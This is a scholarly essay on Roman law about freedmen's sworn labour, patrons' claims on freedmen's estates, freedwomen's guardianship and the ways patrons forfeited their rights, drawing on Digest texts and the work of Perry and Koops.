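The edict separated freedmen from slaves more clearly, because a slave owed all his time and a freedman only what he had promised. Perry doubts that it reduced the amount of work much, since nothing stopped a patron from asking for a large number of days. His doubt seems justified, because a slave who wanted his freedom was in no position to bargain over the number. More than three centuries after Rutilius, Ulpian still explained the praetor's rules on labour by saying that patrons' demands had grown excessive and oppressive (D. 38.1.2).

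The praetor also refused to enforce promises that a patron had imposed "to burden freedom" (*onerandae libertatis causa*). Ulpian defines these as promises that the patron could leave unenforced until the freedman offended him, so that the freedman lived in constant fear and would put up with anything (D. 44.5.1). Ulpian applies the same rule to promises made some time after release, if the freedman clearly made them out of fear or excessive respect.

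The partnership that Rutilius still allowed closely fits this definition, because the patron could claim a share of the freedman's property whenever the freedman failed to show him respect. Labeo, writing under Augustus, held that a partnership a freedman granted in return for freedom was void (D. 38.1.36). By then praetors had instead given patrons a fixed share of the freedman's estate at his death.

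Patrons also tried to write penalties into contracts for labour. Paul discusses a freedman's promise to pay twenty sesterces if he did not work for ten days (D. 38.1.39). The clause could have been treated as a disguised penalty, and the patron would then have got nothing. The praetor instead treated the freedman as having promised only the ten days' work. The freedman then argued that the patron could not recover more than twenty sesterces, since the patron himself had valued the work at that sum. Paul rejected this because the freedman could not object to the clause as unfair and also rely on it.

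### What a patron could not ask for

Callistratus held that a patron could demand only work that involved no disgrace and no danger to life. A freed gladiator therefore did not have to fight for his patron, and a freed prostitute did not owe him sex, even if she still earned her living that way.

Perry points out that the patron could still visit the same woman as a paying client. Perry thinks Callistratus objected to sex as an obligation because it would have made the patron too much like a master. He also infers from the passage that patrons normally claimed freedwomen's professional work, since otherwise Callistratus would not have needed to exclude sex work. This inference is reasonable, but no surviving text describes labour that only women owed.

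A freedman who learned a new trade after his release owed his patron work in that trade, so the patron could profit from skills he had not paid for. If the new trade was disreputable, the freedman instead owed the kind of work he could have done when he was freed (D. 38.1.16). The work also had to suit the age, health, rank and way of life of both patron and freedman. Neratius added that it had to suit the freedman's means and occupation (D. 38.1.50).

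The jurists disagreed over who should pay for a freedman's food on the days he worked for his patron. Sabinus thought the freedman should feed and clothe himself, and that the patron had to feed him only if he could not (D. 38.1.18). Javolenus said a patron could not impose labour on terms that left the freedman to support himself (D. 38.1.33). Neratius let the patron either feed him or leave him enough time to earn his keep. Gaius also required that the freedman have days of his own to earn a living, and Paul adds that the praetor would otherwise refuse the patron the labour. Several jurists also required time for rest and care of the body.

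According to Proculus, a freedman in the provinces had to come to Rome if his patron lived there, but the days he spent travelling counted towards the services he owed (D. 38.1.20). Proculus did not expect him to follow a patron who chose to wander about the world. Javolenus held that the patron had to pay for food and transport. A freedman could not join the army if his patron would lose by it (D. 38.1.43).

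### Women, marriage and children

A freedwoman over fifty no longer had to work for her patron (D. 38.1.35). Paul does not explain the rule, and Perry finds no equivalent for men. A woman's duty also ended if she rose to a rank at which such work would be improper. Pomponius, who reports this, gives no example, but Wolfgang Waldstein thought he meant a woman who had married a man of high standing.

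A male patron who consented to his freedwoman's marriage lost his claim to her labour while the marriage lasted. The jurist Hermogenian explains that such a woman ought to be at her husband's service (D. 38.1.48). But a patroness who consented to the marriage could still claim the woman's labour, as could a patron's daughter or granddaughter. Perry concludes that the jurists objected to the wife owing service to two men at once, which might cast doubt on her sexual honour, rather than to the demands on her time. This explanation fits the rule well, because a day's work for a patroness took as much of the wife's time as a day's work for a patron.

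A freedwoman's marriage released her from the labour she owed only if her patron approved it, and his failure to object did not count as approval. Perry thinks that a marriage without his approval was probably valid but left the labour owing. If the patron was a boy, his guardian had to confirm his consent. If the woman had two patrons and only one agreed, the other kept his claim. A freedman's marriage did not change what he owed (D. 38.1.13).

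If a freedwoman's marriage ended, most jurists let the patron call for her labour again. Perry sees a hint that this right was worth money in Petronius's novel, where a clerk reading the day's accounts to the rich freedman Trimalchio includes the divorce of one of his freedwomen. A patron who had married a freedwoman himself, or lived with her as his concubine, could not sue her for labour (D. 38.1.46).

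Augustus's marriage legislation also released some freedmen from sworn labour, in a clause that Paul quotes (D. 38.1.37). A freedman with two children in his legal power, or with one who had reached the age of five, no longer owed his patron labour, gifts or anything else that he had promised in return for freedom. The exemption did not cover stage performers or people who hired themselves out to fight wild beasts. Roman women did not have legal power over their children, so the clause as Paul quotes it could help only fathers.

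The jurists interpreted the clause generously. Pomponius held that a freedman who had lost a child, then promised labour, and then had another child was free of the debt, because the dead child counted along with the living one. The exemption covered days the patron had already called for and also protected the freedman's sureties. Julian applied it even if the patron had already sued. But once the court had given judgment, the freedman owed money, and the birth of a child could not cancel that debt.

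### A painter who swore a hundred days

Suppose a painter swore to give his patron a hundred days of work. The patron could not have them all at once. Julian considered a painter's promise to deliver a hundred days "today" void, because nobody could keep it (D. 38.1.24), and the painter also needed time to earn a living. The jurists set no fixed number of days per month, but if the patron took five, the debt would last twenty months.

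The following table tracks a less orderly case.

| What happens | Days left | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The painter swears the oath | 100 | No day falls due until the patron calls for it |
| He spends ten days travelling to Rome | 90 | Travelling time counts towards the debt (Proculus) |
| The patron calls for ten days, but the painter works six and is ill for four | 80 | The patron loses the days of illness (Pomponius) |
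| He paints until noon and goes home | 80 | Part of a day does not count (Pomponius) |
| He refuses to work for ten days, and the patron sues and wins | 70, and he owes 40 sesterces | The court values the missed work at its price for hire (Alfenus) |
| He now has two living children | 0, but he still owes 40 sesterces | Children end the debt of labour but not a judgment (Julian) |

The rule on illness is generous. A hired craftsman who missed four days would ordinarily have had to make them up or lose his pay, but the painter owed neither work nor money for them. Paul treated a statuliber's illness in much the same way.

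Koops observes that a freedman could agree to pay his patron money instead of working, but the patron could not force him to. Without such an agreement, a freed painter, for example, could insist on painting. Celsus accepted an exchange of this kind when a patron left his freedman a legacy on condition that he swear to pay the patron's son ten gold coins in place of labour (D. 38.1.7). The freedman could presumably have avoided the payment by refusing the legacy.

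A patron could not simply hire out his freedman and collect the wages. Julian distinguished between a patron who had to hire out his freedman to benefit from his skill and one who just wanted the money (D. 38.1.25). A man of modest means who had freed a comic actor could hardly put on plays at home, so Julian did not regard him as taking wages in place of labour when he hired the actor out. He said the same of doctors who had freed other doctors. But a patron who could have used the work himself and chose to rent it out was taking wages. A patron could still send his freedman to work for friends. Julian expected a freed doctor to treat his patron's friends without charge, and a freed actor to perform at their parties, since a patron was not always ill or giving parties himself (D. 38.1.27).

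### Competing with the patron

A patron could use labour to keep his freedman out of business. Alfenus Varus was asked about a doctor who wanted to make his freedmen follow him about instead of practising, because he thought he would then have many more patients (D. 38.1.26). Alfenus held that the doctor was entitled to do this, as long as he asked only for honourable services, let them rest at midday, and allowed them to look after their dignity and health.

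The doctor then asked what he could recover if his freedmen refused. Alfenus set the amount at what their labour would have cost to hire, not at what the doctor would have gained by keeping them from their patients. This considerably weakened the first half of his answer. A freedman who could earn more in a day from his own patients than his labour would cost to hire would do better to refuse, pay the damages and keep practising, unless he feared a charge of ingratitude. Besides, the doctor could interfere only on the days his freedmen had promised him.

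On days when he owed his patron no labour, a freedman could work for himself, since the duty of respect did not require him to give up lawful business. Scaevola considered the freedman of a clothes dealer who wanted to open the same business in the same town against his patron's wishes (D. 38.1.45). Scaevola saw no reason to stop him, "if his patron sustains no injury thereby". By injury he probably meant some unspecified wrong beyond ordinary competition, because a rival shop usually takes some customers and a literal reading would defeat the permission. Another of his rulings, on competition in the same colony, has no such condition.

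### Repaying a price or serving a patron

Koops argues that promised labour worked as if the slave had borrowed the price of his freedom from his master and then paid it back in instalments. A patron who had accepted money for freedom could not demand labour too, as one would expect if the two were alternatives. Masters also made a statuliber's freedom conditional on days of labour. A slave might therefore work a set number of days before or after release. Koops sees little economic difference between the two, although in law a man who worked afterwards was already free. Similarly, an early fifth-century ruling required a Roman ransomed from the enemy to repay the ransom or work off the debt within five years.

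Perry thinks that the jurists cared more about service to the patron than about profit, relying mainly on the limits they placed on hiring freedmen out. Three other rules also support him: a freedman could not be forced to pay cash, attendance did not pass to heirs, and a second child released the freedman from his services. A lender would not normally accept the first two rules, and certainly not the third.

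Diocletian's price edict can be used to compare the value of a freedman's sworn labour with his price as a slave. Koops reports that the edict allowed up to twice as much for a skilled slave as for an unskilled one, so 60,000 denarii for a skilled man of working age, and 50 to 75 denarii for a day of skilled labour. At those rates, a hundred days were worth 5,000 to 7,500 denarii, a twelfth to an eighth of the slave's price. The thousand days in Celsus's example were worth 50,000 to 75,000 denarii, close to the full price. They would have filled four working years, or sixteen if the patron took one working day in four. These proportions are only rough, because the edict set maximum prices and was issued well after Celsus wrote.

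A promise of a thousand days therefore looks like a purchase on credit, while a hundred days seems more like a useful token of gratitude. But jurists chose round numbers for convenience, and no source records how many days freedmen usually promised. Koops's explanation works best for skilled work, which passed to heirs and which a craftsman could do for other people. Perry's works better for attendance, where the patron wanted a particular person at his side. It also better explains the doctor in Alfenus's case, who did not need the labour and wanted only to keep his freedmen away from their patients, though his motive was profit. Koops considers the claim on the freedman's estate more valuable to the patron than labour or any other right, and a patron could have that claim in addition to either labour or a price.

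## The patron's claim on the freedman's estate

When a freedman died, his patron could often claim part of what he left, and sometimes all of it. Unlike the patron's right to the freedman's labour, this claim did not depend on a promise. It grew in stages between the Twelve Tables of about 450 BC and a statute of AD 9. Gaius explains in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law* why the praetor intervened between those two dates.

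### From the Twelve Tables to the praetor's half

Under the Twelve Tables, a patron inherited only if his freedman left neither a will nor a direct heir. Direct heirs (*sui heredes*) were people in the dead man's legal power who became independent when he died. They were usually his children, but could include an adopted child or a wife whose marriage had placed her in his power. A freedman could therefore leave everything to a friend by will, and the patron had no remedy.

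Perry points out that the patron's claim was not a special privilege. If a freeborn Roman died without a will or direct heirs, his estate went to his agnates, his relatives through the male line. A freedman had no agnates because the law did not recognise a slave's family, so his patron took their place.

Gaius saw no injustice in a natural child excluding the patron from the estate, but he thought it clearly unfair for an adopted child or a wife to do so. A freedman could choose to adopt or marry, even late in life.

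In the late Republic the praetor required a freedman who made a will to leave his patron half of his estate. If he left less, the patron could ask for possession of the missing share against the will (*bonorum possessio contra tabulas*). The praetor could not make anyone an heir in the strict sense, but this grant put the patron in the same position as an heir. If the freedman left no will, the patron could take half from an adopted son, a wife in the freedman's power or a daughter-in-law in his son's power.

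Natural children still excluded the patron, even if the freedman had released them from his power or given them up for adoption, as long as he left them something. Ulpian, following Marcellus, held that any share was enough (D. 38.2.6), so apparently a freedman could leave a twelfth to his son and the rest to a friend, and his patron would get nothing. But a child whom he had disinherited, or who refused the inheritance, did not exclude the patron.

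Ulpian gives a different reason for the praetor's rule, saying that the share at death replaced what freedmen used to give in life under the old partnerships with their patrons (D. 38.2.1). This would explain why the praetor chose a half, the share of an equal partner, but not why a natural child defeated the claim, since a partner's share would not normally depend on whether the other partner had children. Gaius's reason fits that exception better. According to Perry, Romans probably also saw the claim as compensation for the loss of a slave.

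### How a patron collected his share

A freedman could satisfy his patron's claim by naming him heir to half the estate, or by making up the half with legacies and gifts that took effect at death. A careful freedman also named the patron's children as substitutes in case the patron died first (D. 38.2.5). A patron who accepted a legacy under the will could not normally challenge the will, because the jurists thought it absurd to approve one part and reject another.

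Julian considered a freedman who left half his estate to his patron and an outsider jointly (D. 38.2.20). This gave the patron only a quarter, so the other heirs, including the outsider, had to give up another quarter between them in proportion to their shares. If the estate was worth 120,000 sesterces, the patron had 30,000 and needed another 30,000. The outsider's share fell from 30,000 to 20,000, and the remaining heirs' combined share fell from 60,000 to 40,000.

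Javolenus let a patron claim his share even when the freedman's debts exceeded his assets (D. 38.2.36). He thought the patron should judge for himself what the estate was worth to him, since the patron might want land where his ancestors were buried or a slave he was fond of.

### The rule for large estates

The *lex Papia Poppaea* of AD 9 gave patrons a claim on a freedman's estate even when he had natural children, if he left at least 100,000 sesterces and fewer than three children. The patron then took the same share as each child, whether or not there was a will. Gaius says that the statute increased patrons' rights over richer freedmen, but he does not explain why. The law was part of Augustus's legislation to encourage citizens to have legitimate children, which would explain why a third child removed the claim.

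The table shows what the patron could claim from an estate of 120,000 sesterces if the freedman made a will in favour of the people listed.

| Heirs in the will | Twelve Tables | Praetor's edict | *Lex Papia Poppaea* |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| One natural child | 0 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Two natural children | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Three natural children | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the freedman had no children and made no will, his patron could take the whole 120,000 under all three sets of rules.

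With two children, the patron and each child received 40,000. With three, the patron received nothing and each child still received 40,000, so the third child did not reduce the other two's shares.

The threshold also meant that a richer father could leave his child less. An only child could inherit all of an estate of 99,000 sesterces, but only 60,000 from one of 120,000. The estate had to reach 198,000 before an only child again received 99,000. With two children, it had to reach 148,500 before they received that amount between them.

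### Gifts that cheated the patron

A freedman could try to avoid the claim by giving his property away before he died. Patrons had two legal actions to undo such transfers, the Fabian action if the freedman had left a will and the Calvisian action if he had not. According to Koops, both were available by the first century AD.

The patron's share normally came from the property the freedman had when he died, but the praetor also gave the patron a share of anything the freedman had fraudulently removed, as if it were still part of the estate (Ulpian, D. 38.2.3). If a childless freedman with 120,000 sesterces gave a friend 40,000 to keep it from his patron, and left the remaining 80,000 to an outsider, the patron could claim 40,000 from the estate and 20,000 from the gift. This gave him the same 60,000 he would have received had the gift not been made. If the freedman left no will, the patron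 was entitled to the whole estate, so he could presumably recover the whole gift.

Koops concludes that a freedman could not avoid the claim by giving property to his children before he died. This applied only if the patron had a claim. If a freedman worth 50,000 sesterces left his estate to his natural son, the patron was entitled to nothing, so an earlier gift could hardly have cheated the patron. Ordinary spending was presumably safe too, since Ulpian allowed a challenge only where there was fraud.

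### The patron's children and the assignment of freedmen

If the patron died first, his claim passed to his sons and other descendants in the male line. An outsider he had named as heir got nothing from a citizen freedman's estate.

Gaius writes that even children whom the patron had disinherited kept the right. But Julian and Ulpian generally denied a disinherited son possession against a freedman's will (D. 38.2.10, 12). Gaius may have been thinking of the older right to inherit when there was no will. Ulpian made an exception for a son disinherited without ill will, for example because he was insane or too young to manage property.

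Women had weaker claims. Before AD 9, a patroness could inherit if there was no will or direct heir, but had no right to the praetor's half. The *lex Papia Poppaea* gave a patroness nearly the same right as a male patron had under the edict if she was freeborn and had two children, or was a freedwoman and had three. A freedman whose patroness was childless could therefore still leave everything to a friend. A patron's daughter needed three children before she could claim half from an outsider or an adopted child.

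The patron's surviving children normally shared a freedman's estate equally. Under Claudius, the senate let a patron with two or more children in his power assign a freedman or freedwoman to one of them (D. 38.4.1). After the patron's death, that child became the sole patron, as if he or she had freed the slave. The patron could make the assignment in his will, by word of mouth or even with a gesture, and could revoke it. If the chosen child died without children, the others recovered their rights.

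Julian discussed a freedman whose two patrons had died, one leaving one son and the other leaving two. All three sons would have equal claims, so if the freedman died without a will or children and left 120,000 sesterces, each would receive 40,000. But if the father of two had assigned the freedman to one of his sons, Julian thought that son should also take his brother's share. He would then receive 80,000, and the other patron's son would still receive 40,000.

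### Why freedwomen had less freedom to make a will

A freedwoman's patron was also her guardian (*tutor*), even when she was an adult. She needed his approval to make a will, promise a dowry, free a slave formally, transfer certain important kinds of property, or enter a marriage that placed her in her husband's power. Most women under guardianship could ask a magistrate to make the guardian agree, but a freedwoman could not have her patron compelled in this way.

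A freedwoman had no direct heirs, since her children were not in her legal power. If she died without a will, everything went to her patron. If she wanted to make a will, he could withhold his approval until she named him as heir. Gaius remarks that a patron who approved a will that left him nothing had only himself to blame. The half share that the praetor granted patrons made little difference to a man who had freed a woman, as he could already secure the whole estate.

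When the patron died, his guardianship of a freedwoman passed to his male descendants. Perry notes it could even pass to a young son who needed a guardian himself and could not legally approve anything. If the patron was away, the freedwoman could get a temporary guardian for an urgent matter such as collecting an inheritance or arranging a dowry, but she could not replace the patron permanently.

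A law usually attributed to Claudius ended the automatic guardianship of freeborn women by their male relatives, but kept patrons as guardians of freedwomen. Gaius found no good reason for adult women to have guardians. Perry concludes that legislators were protecting the patron's financial interest. This seems right, since they kept full guardianship for women whose guardians expected to inherit from them.

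Under the *lex Papia Poppaea*, a freedwoman with four children could make a will without her patron's approval, but he received a share of her estate equal to that of each child who survived her. From an estate of 120,000 sesterces, he took 24,000 if all four were alive and 30,000 if one had died. If she had outlived them all, Gaius says the patron took everything. By contrast, a patron had no claim on the estate of a freedman with three living children.

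Few women can have benefited. Koops thinks that only children born free counted, and owners often freed women after their childbearing years. He suggests that Septimia Dionisias, who is named in an inscription, may have qualified.

In AD 178 the senate passed the *senatus consultum Orphitianum*, which let children inherit from a mother who died without a will, ahead of her brothers, sisters and other agnates. Perry says it also put a freedwoman's children ahead of her patron. Before this, a patron who refused to approve a freedwoman's will could expect to inherit her estate. Afterwards, he gained much less by refusing if she had freeborn children, because they could inherit without a will.

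### Whether the estate was worth more than labour

One of the strongest arguments Koops has for ranking the estate above labour is that the claim applied to far more freedmen, as his comparison of the forms of release shows:

| How the slave became free | Could the patron demand labour? | Could the patron's side claim from the estate? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner freed him without payment | Yes, if he promised it | Yes |
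| The owner accepted a price | No | Yes |
| A buyer freed him as the sale required | No | Yes |
| A nominal buyer used the slave's own money | No | No |
| The owner freed him directly by will | No | Yes |
| Someone freed him under a trust | No | Yes |

The entry for an owner who accepted a price matters most, because such an owner could profit twice. An imperial ruling of AD 210 supports Koops on this point. Under the surviving text of Ulpian, however, anyone who took money to free his slave could not obtain possession against the will (D. 38.2.3.4). Koops notes that scholars generally amend this passage. If it is correct as it stands, a patron who had accepted payment might still have inherited when his freedman left no will, but the freedman could have avoided the claim by making one.

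The value of the claim depended on how much the freedman left. If a childless freedman left an outsider an estate worth about twice the price of his freedom, the patron's half would have been roughly enough to buy another slave. Half of even a modest estate could easily be worth more than a hundred days of skilled labour, though perhaps not more than a thousand.

But the freedman's labour was available soon after release, while the patron might wait decades for the estate, and his sons might receive it instead. A single child could also end both claims. Once that child reached five, the freedman owed no more sworn labour, and if the child inherited an estate below 100,000 sesterces, the patron got none of it. Most freedmen's estates must have been well below this limit. Koops describes the cavalryman Antonius Silvanus as moderately wealthy, with an estate of perhaps 4,000 denarii, which is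 only 16,000 sesterces.

Koops replies that owners often freed men aged between thirty and forty, which left the freedmen limited time to raise children. Only freeborn children counted, he says, so a son born in slavery would not have barred the patron's claim even if the freedman had later bought and freed him. The claim on the estate was therefore probably worth more to patrons as a group than labour was, because it applied so widely and a few rich freedmen could leave large sums. The return to any one patron was uncertain, and many must have received nothing.

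### The incentive to save

A citizen freedman had more reason to save than a slave or a Junian Latin. He could spend whatever he earned, and a natural child could inherit his whole estate if it stayed below 100,000 sesterces. The patron's claim took most from a childless man who wanted to provide for a friend or an unrecognised relative. He could leave that person only half of his savings but could spend all of them on himself, so the rule gave him a reason to spend more and leave less.

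For a freedman with one or two children, the incentive to build up an estate changed sharply at 100,000 sesterces. An additional 20,000 could reduce an only child's inheritance by almost 40,000. But a man who expected to reach 300,000 still had good reason to keep accumulating wealth, and one with three children had no reason to stop. Even a father worried about the threshold might have wanted the money for his own lifetime. It is hard to know how many freedmen limited their wealth for the sake of their heirs.

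The patron had a reason to help his freedman prosper. Koops suggests that patrons let freedmen keep what remained of their peculium as capital for a business, expecting the money to return with a profit when the freedman died. Many skilled freedmen worked in the patron's family business, where he could watch their savings grow. This motive is plausible if the freedman had no children, but a patron could not count on getting anything back from a freedman who had a child and only a small shop.

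### Justinian's reform of AD 531

Justinian rewrote these rules in a law of AD 531, which he issued in Greek so that everyone could understand it. He set the limit at 100 gold coins, which he treated as equal to the old 100,000 sesterces. Freedmen and freedwomen with less could leave their property by will to anyone. If they had no children and made no will, the patron still inherited everything.

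In estates above the limit, any child or more distant descendant who inherited now excluded the patron, so a freedman no longer needed three children to protect his estate. If a childless freedman made a will, the patron could claim a third of the estate instead of half. From an estate of 120 gold coins left to an outsider, the patron received 40 rather than 60. His third was free of legacies and other charges, which the other heirs had to pay.

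Justinian also recognised family ties formed in slavery, so a freedman's son no longer lost his inheritance because he had been born a slave. If parents and children had all become free, the children could inherit from their parents and from one another, and the patron had no claim when they did.

For freedmen without such heirs, Justinian extended the patron's claim to his collateral relatives as far as the fifth degree. If the patron's own line had died out, the estate of a childless freedman who left no will could go to the patron's cousin.

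## What the patron owed and how he lost his rights

A patron who could claim a freedman's labour and part of his estate also had duties to him. Perry finds two specific duties in the jurists: to support a freedman in need, and not to treat him as a slave. The patron was also guardian to some of the people he freed, and was expected by custom to help the others establish themselves. The law seldom forced him to do any of this, but it usually took away some of his rights if he refused.

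### Support, guardianship and protection

In principle, patron and freedman owed each other support. A single title of the Digest, translated in *The Civil Law*, covers the maintenance of children, parents, patrons and freedmen. But the penalties were unequal. A freedman who abandoned a poor patron risked punishment. According to Modestinus, a patron who refused to feed a poor freedman lost only the labour he had imposed and his share of the freedman's estate, and did not have to provide the food even if he could afford it (D. 25.3.6).

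The *lex Aelia Sentia* of AD 4 imposed this penalty. The patron and anyone else with an interest in the promised labour lost their right to it, and the patron and his children lost their claim to the freedman's estate (D. 38.2.33). The patron could still accept whatever the freedman left him by will. A later emperor ruled more broadly that a patron who did not support his freedman lost the right of patronage (D. 37.14.5.1).

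The patron was guardian of freed boys until puberty and of freedwomen at any age. A guardian was supposed to protect his ward's property, but the older jurists based the patron's guardianship on his hope of inheriting that property, and it was hardly a service to a grown freedwoman. As Perry explains from Gaius (1.165), the Twelve Tables did not expressly make patrons guardians. But they gave a freeborn person's male-line relatives both the inheritance and the guardianship, so the jurists assumed that a patron who had the right to inherit should also be guardian.

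Other help, such as money or a recommendation to influential people, depended on custom. One protective duty had legal consequences, though it did not help a living freedman. A patron was supposed to avenge his freedman's murder. The heir of a murdered man had to have the household slaves questioned under torture before he accepted the estate. Julian held that if a freedman's heir failed to do this, the patron could not claim his share against the will either, since the patron too should have avenged the death (D. 38.2.37).

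The patron's duty to treat his freedman as free was more useful to the freedman than the duty to feed him. The freedman could sue for insult if his patron flogged him, but he had no comparable action to make his patron provide food.

### What cost a patron his rights

Scott translates most of the rulings on forfeiture, which lie scattered through several books of the Digest.

| What the patron did | What he lost | Text |
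|---|---|---|
| Refused to support a freedman in need | Labour and the estate; later the patronage itself | D. 38.2.33; D. 37.14.5.1 |
| Made a freedman swear not to marry or have children | All rights over him, for the patron's children too | D. 37.14.6; D. 37.14.15 |
| Accused him of a capital crime | Succession without a will, and the claim against a will | D. 37.14.10–11; D. 38.2.14 |
| Tried to have him declared a slave | The claim against a will | D. 38.2.14; D. 38.2.16 |
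| Forced him to hand over his wages | Not stated, but presumably all rights | D. 40.9.32 |
| Collected money promised in order to burden his freedom | The claim against a will | D. 38.1.32 |
| Sold him a release from what he had promised for his freedom | The claim against a will, at least for the patron's son | D. 38.2.37 |
| Freed a slave at a testator's request and took a legacy, but declined to be guardian to the child named in the will | All rights, though he was still the patron | D. 37.14.3 |

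The last case shows that a freed person could benefit from a wrong done to somebody else. A testator left a man a slave woman to free and named him as a child's guardian. The man freed her, took his legacy and then had himself excused from the guardianship. The emperors Severus and Antoninus punished him by removing his rights over the woman.

### Oaths against marriage and children

A patron had a motive to keep his freedman childless, because children could deprive him of the freedman's labour and estate. The *lex Aelia Sentia* therefore took away all of a patron's rights if he made a freedman or freedwoman swear not to marry or have children. Paul applied the same penalty to a patron who merely allowed such an oath (D. 37.14.6). If the patron's son imposed the oath without his father's knowledge, the father kept his rights.

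The jurists tied the rule closely to its purpose. It did not protect a castrated freedman, since the statute concerned people who could have children. If a patron made a freedwoman swear to marry him, but only to stop her from marrying anyone else, Julian treated the oath as a ban on marriage. He did allow a freedwoman's oath not to marry while her children were below the age of puberty, because it did not condemn her to permanent widowhood (D. 40.9.31).

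Augustus's marriage law also cancelled the oath itself, provided that the freed person wanted to make a lawful marriage. Scott translates *remittitur* as "permit", but it means that the law waived the oath. Without the waiver, a pious freedman might have felt bound by his oath even after his patron had lost every right over him.

When one patron forfeited his rights, his share could go to another patron instead of the freedman's chosen heir. Julian considered a freedman with two patrons, only one of whom had forfeited his rights by making the freedman swear not to marry (D. 38.2.24). If the freedman had no children and left 120,000 sesterces to a friend, the patrons could normally claim half, or 30,000 each. Julian gave the innocent patron both shares, so he received 60,000 and the friend still received 60,000.

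### Capital charges and claims of slavery

A patron also lost his claim if he accused his freedman of a crime punishable by death or by exile with loss of citizenship. Scaevola extended this to charges that would have sent the freedman to the mines. The rule applied only if the patron was over twenty-five and pursued the case until sentence. Testifying against the freedman or finding someone else to accuse him had the same effect, but speaking as the accuser's advocate did not (D. 38.2.14).

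A patron's son had several excuses for accusing a freedman. He could bring a counter-charge against a freedman who had accused him of treason. He could also accuse a freedman who had been his father's doctor of murdering the father. Ulpian thought the son should keep his claim even if this charge proved false, because a son who failed to avenge his father risked losing the inheritance. Paul excused a daughter called Titia, who had accused a freedman because her dead father had complained of the man in a letter.

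Tryphoninus says that the praetor had only false accusers in mind (D. 38.2.15), so a patron who secured a conviction kept his claim. If a court condemned the freedman to death, the patron still took the share he would have received had the freedman died naturally, and the Treasury could take the rest. The rule discouraged patrons from inventing capital charges but posed little risk to those with good evidence.

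Jurists disagreed about whether an accuser's disgrace should also exclude his children from the freedman's estate. Proculus thought it should, but Julian disagreed. The emperors Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus at first followed Proculus in a reply to a woman named Caesidia Longina. When a similar case came before the praetor Volusius Maecianus, he felt bound by their reply. The emperors then discussed the question with him and other jurists and adopted Julian's view, so the accuser's children could claim the estate even though he could not (D. 37.14.17).

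A patron who tried to have his freedman declared a slave faced a similar penalty. He could not avoid it by claiming only a share in the man, or only the right to use him, since either claim implied that the man was a slave. But the patron kept his rights if he dropped the case before judgment, or if he won through an honest mistake and then let the freedman remain free (D. 38.2.16).

### Taking money instead of work

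The *lex Aelia Sentia* let a patron accept wages that his freedman offered, but forbade him to force the freedman to hand them over (D. 40.9.32). A violation could be hard to prove if the contract mentioned only labour. Octavenus looked at the patron's conduct, and held that a patron who had stipulated for days of work broke the law if he had plainly wanted the wages all along. But Paul accepted a contract for a hundred days of work or five gold coins for each day, because the freedman could always choose to work (D. 37.14.6).

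A patron could also lose his claim through a sale to which the freedman agreed. Julian held that if a patron took money to release his freedman from the services and gifts promised in return for freedom, the patron's son could not afterwards claim a share of the freedman's estate against the will (D. 38.2.37), apparently because the family had already been paid.

A patron's son, Sempronius, wrote to his freedman Zoilus granting him full power to make a will, to reward his constant loyalty. Paul held that the letter did not give Zoilus that power (D. 38.2.47), although Sempronius would have lost his claim on the estate if he had falsely accused Zoilus of a capital crime.

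### Slaves whom their owners abandoned

According to Suetonius, some owners left sick slaves on the island of the healing god Aesculapius, in the Tiber at Rome, to avoid the trouble of treating them. The emperor Claudius declared these slaves free and ruled that those who recovered did not have to return to their masters. An owner who killed a sick slave was liable for murder. The Digest has only one sentence on the edict. In Scott's translation, it gives freedom to a slave abandoned for a serious infirmity and does not mention recovery (D. 40.8.2).

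The edict punished the owner less than it seems to, because the slave became only a Junian Latin. As Justinian later observed, a master who had left a slave to die therefore still took the freedman's property when he eventually died (C. 7.6.1). Justinian ended this by making such slaves citizens and denying the former master any rights as patron.

Vespasian had been stricter with buyers who broke a promise not to prostitute a slave woman. She became free, and the offender gained no claim on her estate. If he had bought her from someone who had made that promise to the original seller, the original seller became her patron (D. 37.14.7).

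### How the manner of release fixed the patron's rights

A patron could lose rights by misconduct, but which rights he had in the first place depended on how the slave had become free. Koops compares six kinds of release in a table adapted from one that Loreti-Lorini published in 1925. "Yes?" marks entries that Koops infers without a direct source, and "some" means that the freedman owed only limited deference.

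| Manner of release | Labour | Succession without a will | Overruling a will | Maintenance | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In the owner's lifetime** | | | | | |
| For free | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By agreement on a price | No | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes |
| By transfer to someone who had to free the slave | No | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Yes |
| By purchase with the slave's own money | No | No | No | No | No |
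| **By will** | | | | | |
| Directly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Some |
| Through a trust | No | Yes | Yes | No | Some |

The maintenance column covers the patron's right to support from his freedman, and no column shows what the freedman could expect from the patron.

Koops explains the pattern by how much the patron gave up. An owner who freed a slave without payment gave up the most and received every right. One who took a price had already recovered some or all of his loss, so he could not demand labour as well. Someone who bought a slave with the slave's own money was the buyer in name only, and the freedman owed him almost nothing.

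The sacrifice also had to be voluntary. An heir who freed a slave because a will obliged him to lost as valuable an asset as a generous owner did, but he could not demand labour. Ulpian says that people freed in this way are not our freedmen on the same footing as those we free without compulsion (D. 38.1.13). He reasons similarly about a buyer who broke his promise to free a slave. Once free, the slave was still the buyer's freedman, but Ulpian doubts that the buyer could accuse him of ingratitude, since the buyer had not freed him (D. 40.9.30).

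The principle explains the patron's right to labour much better than his right to the estate. An heir who had freed a slave only because a trust required it could still override the freedman's will and claim half his property, just as an owner who had freed a slave out of generosity could. Koops points out that this claim kept manumission by will from depleting the family's wealth, which seems to have mattered more here than how much the patron had sacrificed.

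The table may also overstate how certain it is that a patron who had accepted a price could overrule the freedman's will. Koops's view that he could depends on the usual correction of Ulpian's text (D. 38.2.3). Julian's decision on the sale of promised services gives the uncorrected passage some support, since there too a patron who had taken cash could leave his family without a claim against the will. Paul likewise made a patron choose, when his freedman died, between what the man still owed for his freedom and a part of the estate (D. 37.14.20). The imperial ruling of AD 210 supports Koops and is more direct evidence than either, but the jurists may have disagreed.

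### The freedman of a dead master

The *orcinus*, the freedman of a dead master, was among the most independent freedmen. The heir had not chosen to free him and, in Koops's view, had sacrificed nothing. If the slave had to pay the heir or work for him before becoming free, the heir was even better off than if the slave had been freed unconditionally.

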